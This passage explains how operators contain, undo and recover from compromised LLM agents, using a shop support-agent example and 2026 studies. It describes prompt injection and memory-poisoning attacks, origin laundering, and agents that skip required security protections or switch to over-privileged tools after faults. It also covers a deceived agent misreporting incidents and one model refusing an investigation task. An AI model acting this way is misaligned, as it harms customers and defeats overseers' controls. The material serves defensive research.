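| Atomix | 0 |

The saga did badly because it had usually sent the email before the task failed. Two other established methods also sent no emails for failed tasks, but only after the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Each method delivered all 500 emails that it should have sent, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. However, Atomix relies on somebody classifying each tool correctly. When the researchers put email in the wrong class, most of the protection disappeared.

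In a separate test on simulated retail customer service, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind, and a method that restores checkpoints finished 16, which is not a meaningful difference. Six other methods finished between 0% and 7% of tasks. Atomix's main advantage over checkpoints is therefore that it holds back irreversible actions.

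*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of where each result came from. The system makes local changes in a separate copy, holds external actions in an outbox, and examines the whole task before committing anything. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log file that contains a secret key, summarises the file and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message may disclose the key. Before sending the message, Cordon can trace it back to the log file.

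Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. An ordinary agent committed a violation in every one, and adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the violations. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. Across five rollback scenarios, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the system passed all 15 checks that it could resume correctly. The researchers set up the comparison themselves, so independent attacks on Cordon would be a better test. They also report that tasks finished about a quarter faster with Cordon than with an ordinary agent, but this excludes time spent waiting for approvals, which may be the largest delay in a busy workplace.

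Atomix holds actions but leaves other software to check whether they are right, so if a compromised agent completes an attacker's task, Atomix will release the attacker's email. The shop's policy engine should therefore check the queued actions just before their release, when it can check them all together. In Cordon, this check is part of the decision to commit.

Holding also doesn't suit tasks that need a reply partway through. If the agent has to ask a customer for a photo before settling a claim, it can't hold the question until the claim is settled. The shop has to split the work into two transactions, one that ends with the question and another that starts with the answer. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise recommend that a transaction cover one phase of the agent's work instead of an entire long-running workflow.

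Even a transaction can't guarantee that two external actions happen together. If the shop releases a refund and an email, the refund may succeed and the email fail, because the bank and the mail server don't coordinate. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action took effect. The shop should send the refund first, because a customer who is missing only the email is easier to satisfy than one who was told about a refund that never arrived.

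### Undoing the harm without losing other work

An employee may discover the harm only after the agent has finished many other tasks. Suppose a planted ticket leads the agent to mark a batch of lamps as recalled in the shop's product records early on Monday. An employee notices early on Thursday, after the agent has handled 900 more tickets. Restoring Sunday's backup would remove the false recall, but it would also discard three days of genuine changes. It would erase the records of payments from those days without reversing the payments themselves.

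Selective undo removes the harmful action and whatever depended on it, and keeps the rest. Retro, an intrusion-recovery system from 2010, did this for a whole computer. It recorded how programs, files and users affected one another. Once an administrator had identified the intruder's action, Retro rolled back the affected files and re-ran the legitimate actions that had used them. It could skip re-running any action whose inputs had not changed.

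An agent system needs a similar record of dependencies. Chen and colleagues write e ⇝* s when an event e influenced an action s, directly or through other events. Cordon uses this relation to look backwards from an action to everything that influenced it. For recovery, the shop would look forwards from the harmful action h:

Affected(h) = {e : h ⇝* e}

Suppose the agent relied on the recall in 12 of the 900 tickets and refunded €60 each time. The shop could repair the damage as follows:

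1. Remove the false recall from the product records.
2. Leave the other 888 tickets alone.
3. Reconsider the 12 refunds without the recall. In 5 cases, a photo shows a broken lamp, so the refund stands.
4. Ask the other 7 customers for their money back, or accept a loss of up to €420.

Selective undo is harder with agents than with ordinary programs because the third step requires new decisions. A model may decide differently for reasons unrelated to the recall, as often happened when Wu and colleagues re-ran tasks. It is therefore better to have an employee review the 12 refunds, or to apply a fixed rule, than to leave them to the agent.

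It is also hard to tell which of the agent's actions depended on the false recall. As with FIDES's labels, the shop has to assume the worst and treat everything the agent did after reading the recall in a given run as affected. That might mean 12 tickets if each ticket has its own run and no shared notes. If the agent carries notes from one ticket to the next, it could mean nearly all 900, and selective undo would preserve little more work than restoring the full backup.

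Summaries can hide dependencies. Ding and colleagues describe a method that withdraws everything derived from a bad record and restores only what passes a new check. They point out that it works only if the system has recorded what was derived from what, and summarising may have destroyed that record. If the agent condenses Monday's work into "several lamp models are faulty", a search for the recall will miss that sentence and any refund based on it.

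Neither Atomix nor Cordon handles harm that is discovered days later. Cordon can roll back local changes only within the transaction that made them, so it cannot automatically undo Monday's mistake on Thursday. The shop then has to rely on its logs, prepared compensations and employees who can work through the affected tickets.

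## Cleaning and restarting the agent

After repairing the refunds and product records, the shop still has to decide whether the support agent is safe to run. Ending its session clears the current prompt, but the harness loads stored notes, summaries, skills and standing instructions into the next session. If one of these contains a planted sentence, the model will read it again. Switching to another model doesn't help, because the new model reads the same notes. Ding and colleagues point out that poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended.

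Some compromises don't involve the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes malware called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 323 software packages in May 2026. It added a command to the settings of coding agents, and the harness ran that command at the start of each session. The command stole credentials again and looked for other projects to copy itself into. Clearing the conversation and changing models would not have stopped the malware from running.

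### Where a compromise can persist

For each place that could contain the compromise, responders need a known-good state, meaning a version for which they have independent evidence that it predates or escaped the compromise. Matsuoka recommends saving the external logs and recording hashes of the model, settings, skills, memory and other stored state before rebuilding any of them. The shop could then work through this list:

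| Place | How to check it | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Trace entries to their sources; search for the planted claim in other words | Keep only entries with a trustworthy origin |
| Retrieval index (a searchable copy of memory or documents) | Search it for entries that responders have deleted | Build a new index from the cleaned entries |
| Summaries | Compare them with the original messages | Summarise the original messages again, without the planted text |
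| Skills | Compare hashes with the approved versions; read any skill the agent wrote | Reinstall the approved versions |
| Tool descriptions | Compare them with the text the shop approved | Restore that text and require approval for changes |
| Startup instructions | List every file and command the harness loads at start-up | Copy them from a store the agent can't edit |
| Scheduled jobs | Find out who created each job and why | Delete them all and re-create the necessary ones |
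| Credentials | List every key the agent could read; look for unexpected use | Revoke them and issue new ones |
| Model weights | Compare hashes with the supplier's originals | Reinstall the originals |

Summaries need particular care. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a summary listed an attacker's blocked transfer as unfinished work, and the policy derived from that summary allowed the transfer.

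An outside supplier can show a harmless tool description during the review and replace it later, so responders should compare the current text with a saved copy of the approved version. If the shop approved a malicious skill in the first place, its hash will still match, and reinstalling it will bring the problem back.

Model weights are the hardest to inspect. Matsuoka cites a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 deliberately poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but the test covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters. He also warns against relying on further training to remove a hidden behaviour. However, he found no public case of investigators confirming one in a released model, so the shop should usually check the other places first.

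### How memory poisoning works

In an ordinary prompt injection, the planted text has to be in the prompt when the agent acts. With memory poisoning, the attacker only has to get the agent to save the text once. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
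- It follows a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful.
- The harness saves a summary, for example when the conversation gets too long.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

The planted text can look like a statement of fact instead of an instruction. In one example, a network guide states that re-entering login details at a certain web address is standard procedure, and the agent saves this as a fact about the network.

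Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and tested two agent harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same open model. They first checked whether the attacker's instruction had reached the agent's memory. If it had, they opened a new session and gave the agent a related request.

| Result | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks that reached memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
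| Of those, attacks that influenced the later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. The researchers also tried four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. The experiment used one model, and some attacks reached it as labelled text instead of through a real tool, so the rates may not apply to other agents. The difference between the harnesses still suggests that an operator can reduce the risk by having the agent save less.

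*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether agents can clean up their memory after an attack. The researchers ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and half of all cases ended with the harm the attacker intended. The researchers then copied each poisoned memory and gave the agent a general request to repair the copy, without identifying the bad entry.

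The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept all the legitimate memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The harness made a large difference. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, 93% of repairs fully succeeded in OpenClaw, compared with 24% in Hermes. Each case ran only once, and a model judged most of the results, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time, but these sources of error are too small to explain the gap between the two harnesses. The shop should therefore test its own combination of software and have employees check any clean-up the agent does.

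### Recording where memories came from

Cleaning up the agent's memory is easier if the system recorded where each entry came from when it was written. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) shows how an attacker can hide an untrusted origin, which the paper calls laundering. The agent may rewrite a planted page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the planted text, or several planted documents may appear to confirm one another.

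In Louck's design, software outside the model labels each entry by the channel it came through. The agent may take consequential actions based on text from its user or a trusted tool, but not on untrusted text. As in FIDES, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted, even if the agent rewords it. If a payee's account number comes from an untrusted memory, the agent needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's one-time approval of that exact payment.

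Louck compared this design with other defences on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Recording what each entry was derived from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

The derivation records failed when the agent's rewriting broke the link to the source, or when the planted text came back through a trusted tool. Origin labels blocked no legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. *SMSR* (2026) supports part of this argument by proving that a fixed filter that judges memories only by their content cannot guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts.

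Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and his guarantees depend on the software identifying each channel correctly. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a related problem with signed entries. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's false entries will have valid signatures. Origin labels also don't stop an agent from repeating a false memory in its answers.

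For recovery, the shop needs to record the exact source as well as the level of trust. If every ticket is labeled only "untrusted", responders can't remove the notes from one malicious ticket without removing everything the agent learned from customers.

### Choosing a restore point

Suppose the support agent's memory holds 4,000 entries. Ten days ago, an attacker attached a forged supplier bulletin to a ticket, claiming that flickering lamps qualify for a refund without a photo. The agent wrote 12 entries from the bulletin and later derived another 90 from those, so 102 entries are poisoned.

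The agent adds 600 entries a week. Last week's backup contains 13 of the 102 poisoned entries, and the agent wrote the other 89 later. Restoring that backup would remove those 89 but discard 511 good entries (600 − 89), and the remaining 13 could lead the agent to write more poisoned entries. A two-week-old backup contains no poisoned entries, but restoring it would discard 1,098 good ones (1,200 − 102).

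Responders could instead delete entries by their recorded origin. Suppose the system recorded the source of all 12 original entries but, when the agent summarised its notes, lost the source of 20 of the 90 entries derived from them. Responders would delete 82 poisoned entries and no good ones, but miss the other 20.

They could also combine the two methods by restoring the two-week-old backup and adding back only the later entries that have complete records and trustworthy sources. If 1,000 of the 1,098 good entries qualify, the shop loses the other 98.

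| Method | Poisoned entries left | Good entries lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restore last week's backup | 13 | 511 |
| Restore the two-week-old backup | 0 | 1,098 |
| Delete by recorded origin | 20 | 0 |
| Restore the two-week-old backup and add back verified entries | 0 | 98 |

The combined method is closest to Matsuoka's advice to rebuild memory from entries with recorded origins instead of restoring a whole database without examining it. It is the safest choice here because it leaves out any entry with an incomplete record. But it requires a backup from before the poisoning began, and responders may not know when that was.

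Deletion by origin can also look more complete than it is. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that responders can measure a rollback only against the derived entries they have discovered. In this example, they could truthfully report removing all 82 known entries while 20 undiscovered ones remained, so they should also search the other 3,918 entries for claims about flickering lamps.

Broad records cause the opposite problem, because they lead the system to delete too many memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that treats everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. To delete memories precisely, the shop should have the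 agent write each one from a small amount of text.

A small comparison of clean-up methods also favours deletion by origin. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, reports a test of seven methods on a memory with 30 poisoned entries. The test scored each method as follows:

score = H(E, U) × R

E measures how much of the poison the method removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well it kept the poison from returning. H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either value is zero, so doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. Deleting by source still failed on entries that mixed poison with genuine facts, which a person has to separate. The test used the format's own record of origins, so independent results would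 be more convincing.

Removing a false memory doesn't supply the correct information. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent had saved a false button name in three related memories. After some methods deleted the false memories, the agent gave a different wrong answer. Replaying the task from the corrected evidence produced the right answer and replacement memories. Likewise, the shop would need to give the agent the actual refund rule for flickering lamps.

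The shop could also erase the whole memory. That scores zero in the comparison, but it might be sensible for the support agent, because customers' orders and payments are in other databases. The agent would lose useful notes about how to handle tickets, but employees could write the most important ones again. The loss would be much greater for a personal assistant that has learned its owner's preferences over two years.

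### Protecting backups and cleaning other agents

A backup is useful only if the compromised agent couldn't change it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which an agent damages its own memory, instructions or settings. The operating system can't easily block these changes, because the agent also makes legitimate changes to the same files with the same permissions. Backups outside the agent's reach survived the attacks and reversed every corruption the researchers tested, but someone still had to determine which backup was clean.

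Matsuoka recommends that ordinary agents have no access to backup credentials and not be able to shorten how long the shop keeps backups. He also recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Then, if the support agent damaged its current memory, responders would still have the copies they need.

Other agents can contaminate a cleaned agent again. Suppose the support and invoicing agents exchange notes every night, and the invoicing agent has already received the false claim about flickering lamps. If responders clean only the support agent, the next exchange may put the claim back in its memory. Matsuoka's procedure therefore turns off automatic synchronisation at the start of the response and keeps restored agents from copying contaminated state from other agents.

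The shop should pause sharing among all the agents that exchanged notes, clean each one, and resume sharing only after all have passed the same checks. It should also reject new entries that trace back to the forged bulletin. Blocking exact copies of the deleted text wouldn't be enough, because another agent may have reworded it.

### Restarting in stages

Before turning the agent back on, responders should meet three conditions:

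1. **Explain the cause.** They should be able to show, on an isolated copy, that the agent fails with the suspected cause present and works correctly without it. *MemPoison* (2026) reports a similar test in which removing the poisoned memories returned most of the affected answers to normal. If the support agent still fails after the clean-up, responders may have missed a copy or misidentified the cause.
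2. **Test the controls.** Employees submit the forged bulletin again, with payments and email disabled. They check that the agent doesn't save the false rule, that the policy engine stops a refund based on it, and that the alarm and pause button work. Matsuoka says tests of such controls should also cover restarts, summaries, restored backups and reinfection by other agents.
3. **Replace the credentials.** The shop replaces every key that the agent, its sub-agents or its tools could read, then tries the old keys to confirm that each service rejects them.

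The agent should then begin with read-only access. Matsuoka would return network and messaging permissions gradually, after new credentials and tests. For the support agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Shortest time before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read tickets and write drafts that nobody sends | One day (300 tickets) |
| 2 | Draft replies and refunds for employees to approve | One week |
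| 3 | Send email to the address on the order | One week |
| 4 | Issue refunds of up to €60, and €100 a day in total | Two weeks |
| 5 | Use its former limits and save notes without review | None |

During the first stage, the policy engine logs and refuses every request to change or send something. If the agent asks to refund a stranger's order, employees can see from the log that the problem remains, and no money is lost. Until the last stage, new notes go into a separate store, where an employee reviews them before the agent can use them.

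Even if the agent handles 300 tickets in a day without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or three tickets a day. A poisoned memory may also do nothing until a customer mentions a particular topic. Ordinary tickets might not trigger the problem for weeks, so employees should include test tickets about flickering lamps.

The shop should decide before the restart what will make it stop again. It could pause the agent and return to the first stage if any of these happen:

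- The agent tries to send customer data to an address that isn't on the order.
- Someone or something tries to use an old credential.
- The false claim from the bulletin reappears in memory.
- Employees find two wrongful refunds in one week.

The refund rule allows for one ordinary mistake, but the first three events are serious enough to stop the agent immediately. If the agent stops again, responders should reopen the investigation, not just delete the latest bad entry.

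### When nobody can find the cause

Sometimes responders can't reproduce a failure because the model behaves differently on each run. They can rerun the original ticket many times on an isolated copy with payments disabled. If the agent fails 2% of the time, 100 runs have about an 87% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If no run fails, the failure may be rarer, or it may depend on something the copy lacks, such as a lost payment confirmation.

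If the shop doesn't want to wait weeks for an explanation, it can rebuild everything the agent uses from known-good versions, issue new credentials and start with an empty memory. Responders should keep the old machines and memory as evidence, in case a later discovery explains what happened. The rebuild removes many possible causes without identifying the actual one, so the shop still has to assume the failure could happen again.

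The shop should decide which permissions to return based on how much harm a repeat of the incident would cause. After an unexplained double refund, it could let the agent issue refunds again, with a limit of €100 a day and a check every evening to keep any further loss small. If the agent disclosed customers' addresses and the cause is still unknown, no such limit would make a repeat acceptable, so employees should keep approving every email, even though checking the drafts takes them 10 hours a day.

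If the agent fails the same way after a complete rebuild, the cause is probably something the rebuild preserved, such as the model, the harness's code or a badly designed tool. The shop should then withdraw the permission involved until someone finds the fault, or give that part of the job back to employees or an ordinary program.

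## Agents that recover by themselves

Employees can't watch an agent all night, so developers want agents to do some of the recovery themselves. In an automatic response to harm, the agent tries to contain and repair damage that has already happened. For example, the support agent might notice that it has changed the wrong customer's delivery address and change it back. Automatic recovery from a tool failure starts before any harm has occurred. If the order service returns an error, for instance, the agent looks for another way to finish the ticket.

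Recovery from tool failures is already routine. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists the recovery features in common agent software. Google's development kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance for each new attempt. OpenAI's kit sends the error to the model as a message, and the model's response determines the next step. An operator who never decided to let an agent improvise after errors may therefore be running one that does.

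### How each kind can cause harm

An automatic response can do harm if an attacker controls the evidence that prompts it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an attack on agents that run computer infrastructure and read logs and measurements to diagnose faults. The attackers sent requests that left misleading entries in those records, which led the agents to compromise their own systems. Filtering the records before the agents read them blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

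Recovery from a tool failure can go wrong even if nobody plants any text. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each do the job, three with narrow privileges and three with broader ones. They made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as lost connections. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in another 35, without trying the third. Six of the eleven models used a broader tool needlessly in more than 30% of tasks.

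Telling the agent which tools are more powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added this information to the tool descriptions for the same 544 tasks, which reduced needless use of the broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, it mainly delayed the switch to a broader tool until the agent had tried the narrow ones. Least privilege is still the more reliable protection, because an agent can't switch to a tool it doesn't have.

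### AIR, step by step

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present a system that has an agent respond to its own incidents. Developers write a rule for each kind of incident. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, and AIR handles this in four steps:

1. **Trigger.** Each rule names a tool. The agent has just run some Python code, so AIR activates the rules for that tool and ignores the others.
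2. **Check.** The rule describes the incident in ordinary language, here a sensitive file in an unprotected folder. The agent inspects the folder and its recent context, and decides whether the description fits.
3. **Remediation.** The rule tells the agent to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed. AIR then has the agent abandon the original task.
4. **New preventive rule.** The agent writes a rule against plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders. AIR compares later plans with this rule and blocks any that match before a tool runs.

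The first three steps deal with harm that has already happened, and only the last can prevent further harm. AIR would therefore detect a leaked customer list only after the email had been sent.

### What the GPT-5 tests found

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on a coding agent, an embodied agent that controls a simulated household robot, and a computer-use agent that operates a web browser. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers gave them risky tasks and counted only those in which an incident actually occurred:

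| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Effective new rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 | 535 |
| Embodied | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Computer use | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Few code incidents were remedied because the researchers considered remediation possible in only 7 of the 25 categories. The agent remedied all 122 incidents in those categories. The remaining 445, nearly four in five, included deleting sensitive files and posting them online, which no later action could fully undo. For these incidents, AIR could at best prevent a repetition.

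The new rules prevented repeat incidents. The researchers ran a sample of risky tasks three times, letting AIR add or refine rules after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none for the coding agent, and from 67 to 5 and then 2 for the embodied agent. Because each round reused the same tasks, the test is weaker evidence about new kinds of incident.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe embodied tasks, even though some closely resembled dangerous ones, such as putting a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. It also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of these and may have failed the others before reaching the steps where a false alarm was likely. With no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, which would interrupt 18 of the support agent's tickets a day.

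The checks also slowed the agents down. Safe embodied tasks took 39.6 seconds instead of 27.4 (1.44 times as long), and safe browser tasks took 90.6 seconds instead of 64.8 (1.40 times). Xiao and colleagues suggest running a simple filter first, so that the model judges only actions that look risky.

People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had repaired it, which leaves room for error. There was also no earlier incident-response system for agents to compare AIR with. In a version of AIR that left the agent to work out its own repair without written instructions, the embodied agent's success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0%, and the computer-use agent's fell from 97.7% to 76.6%. The 97.7% covers only detected incidents. AIR remedied 91.5% of all 47, so the real difference may be smaller, but written repair instructions still seem worth having.

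A model can draft the rules too, but someone should review them. The rules GPT-5 wrote detected between 85% and 96% of incidents, depending on the type of agent, but some required the agent to restore a deleted file, which is often impossible.

### When the compromised agent checks itself

AIR's most serious weakness is that the agent that caused an incident also decides whether one occurred. This can work for honest mistakes, because a bad result is often easier to recognise than a bad plan. For example, a robot that has just poured coffee over a television may be able to see the problem.

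Self-recovery is much less likely to work if an attacker has deceived the agent. Suppose the support agent has emailed out last week's orders because of the planted "audit" request. AIR would then have the agent check whether it has sent customer data to an unauthorised person. The planted text is still in the agent's recent context, so the agent may conclude that the recipient is an auditor and report no incident. Xiao and colleagues propose referring cases to a person when the agent is unsure, but a deceived agent may be very confident.

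An attacker could also exploit the repair. They might write a ticket that convinces the agent a genuine order is fraudulent. The agent would then delete the order as "remediation" and write a rule against similar ones. The tests did not cover attackers who target AIR this way.

The shop should therefore have separate software check for incidents, using facts the agent can't change, such as the address on the order.

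The shop can also restrict which repairs a model may choose. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system for responding to alerts from security software. Its model can choose only from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary code checks the details of each one. A filter for malicious text caught 94.5% of 200 attack variants and wrongly flagged 0.1% of 1,000 harmless log lines. The fixed list was still needed to limit what the model could do when an attack got past the filter. The filter was too slow to check actions in real time, so the system runs with a delay or a person in the loop.

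### A failed scan followed by an upload

An agent may skip a security check to finish its task even when nobody has deceived it. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to upload a report to an outside service. It should scan the report for sensitive information, then confirm that it has permission before uploading the file. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent could safely use another scanner or stop, but it may instead find a different upload tool and send the report unscanned. The user sees that the upload succeeded and has no reason to suspect a problem.

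An attacker can cause this without writing anything the agent reads. If several programs share a daily allowance of scans, the attacker can use it up through one of the other programs. A prompt injection filter has nothing to detect, because the agent receives only a genuine error message.

Ma and colleagues tested seven models on 12 tasks involving files, uploads and database queries. Each task required a protection, such as a backup before changing a file. The researchers ran the tasks without faults, with faults in random places, and with faults aimed at the protection:

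| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Runs missing a protection | Runs that dropped a protection after a fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random fault | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Targeted fault | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Random faults didn't always affect an operation that the agent used, which explains part of the difference between 9 and 41. The agent still finished the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have counted those 39 as successes.

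Agents also skipped a required protection in 84 of the 251 runs without faults. This is just as worrying, because it means an operator can't assume that a model will follow a written security procedure even when every tool works. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it often hadn't used one in the first place. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults.

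The researchers then tested four of the models in more detail. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective service failed once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail up to three times. Clearer error messages made no consistent difference. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead with an unprotected action even after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing.

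### How ARGUS keeps the protection in place

Ma and colleagues built ARGUS to let an agent change how it does a task while still meeting the security conditions. These conditions come from a contract, a set of rules that the operator writes and the agent can't alter. The contract for an upload requires a successful scan and valid permission, but doesn't specify which scanner to use.

The **Security Obligation Manager** keeps track of which conditions the agent still has to meet:

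Uₜ = {o ∈ O(P, aₜ, sₜ) : ¬Valid(o, Eₜ, sₜ)}

Here P is the contract, aₜ is the action the agent proposes at step t, and sₜ is the current state of the files and permissions. O is the set of conditions that apply to the action, and Eₜ is the trusted evidence so far. Uₜ contains every condition without valid evidence, and the action may go ahead only if Uₜ is empty. If the agent has permission but the scan failed, only the scan condition remains in Uₜ. Each scan result applies to only one version of the file, so if the agent edits the report afterwards, it has to scan the new version.

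The **Recovery Plan Validator** tests a proposed workaround on copies of the files and evidence. Suppose the backup service has failed and the agent plans to copy a file itself. The validator accepts the plan if the agent copies the file before changing it, but rejects the plan if the agent copies it afterwards, because the original contents would already be lost. The validator gives an accepted plan an identifier that works only once, and only while the relevant state stays the same.

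The **Effect Enforcement Controller** checks the conditions again just before each real action. It also checks ordinary tool calls, so the agent can't avoid a condition by skipping the validator or choosing another tool. In the shop, a similar controller could require a photo check before certain refunds. If the photo checker failed, the agent could use another approved checker or pass the ticket to an employee, but it couldn't issue the refund without a check.

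### What the ARGUS test shows

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues scheduled 864 runs with four models, and half of the runs had faults in the protective service. A third of the runs had no enforcement. In another third, ARGUS blocked unprotected actions, and in the rest it also suggested safe ways to continue. The agents lost a protection 97 times without enforcement and never in the 576 scheduled runs with it.

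The researchers point out that a correctly placed gate should produce zero, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with suggestions. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The other two models gained less, partly because DeepSeek V4 Pro already finished nearly everything under blocking alone.

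The validator probably contributed little to these gains. It accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. An operator with limited time could start with the final check and clear suggestions, and add the validator later.

Another test covered permissions that changed between planning and acting. The researchers scripted 112 actions whose permission was no longer valid, for example because someone had revoked it. The original version of ARGUS, which relied on the permission it had recorded at the start, rejected none. A version that checked the current permission before each action rejected all 112. Approvals restored by a rollback pose a similar danger.

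All these results depend on the operator's contracts, which must list every sensitive action and set the right conditions for each. If the contract doesn't mention scanning, ARGUS will allow an unscanned upload. Like the shop's policy engine, ARGUS has to cover every route to a sensitive action and run correct checks on evidence that attackers can't forge. The results also require that nothing relevant changes between the final check and the action, which is difficult to guarantee when the action takes place in another company's system. ARGUS can't verify a scanner's accuracy either, so if the scanner misses a customer's address, the upload will meet the contract and still disclose the address.

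### Investigating a compromised machine

An agent other than the one that caused an incident could investigate it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten computers that the researchers had broken into. Each agent received a security product's alerts and a read-only copy of the disk. It had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan, but it didn't carry out the plan.

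Three models graded the reports against a detailed list of findings and fixes. Their scores agreed closely with those of a human expert on a sample. These are the average scores for three of the tested models:

| Model | Finding the problems | Planning the repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in both columns, but its averages cover only nine of the ten machines. It refused on safety grounds to investigate the tenth, which a malicious software package had infected, and produced no report. A company that relies on one model for incident response therefore needs a backup in case that model refuses.

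No model found and fixed everything on any machine, and all 23 were better at finding problems than at planning repairs. They often recommended an obvious first step, such as killing a malicious process, but left out replacing the stolen credentials or checking that the business's services still worked.

The agents also tended to follow the alerts instead of searching the whole disk. By design, only 30–40% of the attackers' actions could trigger an alert. The models averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and connections, but only 58.8% for detecting persistence, the changes an attacker makes to keep access after a restart or clean-up. An automatic repair based on these reports could remove the visible malware but leave the attacker a way back in.

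Agents were still much better than the traditional scanner that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, which scored 2.1% on persistence. Written procedures from experienced responders often improved the agents' work. They raised GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points on another, perhaps because it stopped searching once it had covered the procedure's categories. Newer versions of most models scored higher than older ones, so these figures will soon be out of date. Agents like these could already save investigators time, if someone checks that their repair plans are complete.

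### Which decisions to automate

Some recovery decisions have no single right answer. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of plans for repairing harm an agent had caused and asked which plan they preferred. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, but communication and choice mattered more when the harm affected vulnerable users. Some of the disagreement may reflect careless answers, but a model trained on the average preference could still easily choose a repair that the affected customer would reject.

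A person's approval can also prevent some harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt publicly reported agent incidents offline and tested five models. None of the models caused harm when a user had to confirm the action or when software tracked where the data came from. Checks that only matched the text of an action were weaker, because attackers could reword the action.

The shop could divide its recovery decisions like this:

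| Decision | Who can make it | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed order lookup | The agent | Set a maximum number of retries |
| Retry a refund | The policy engine | It can check whether the first request succeeded |
| Switch to another tool | The agent proposes; the policy engine decides | The new route must meet the same security conditions |
| Pause the agent or isolate a session | A separate monitor | Waiting may increase the harm, and an employee can reverse the pause |
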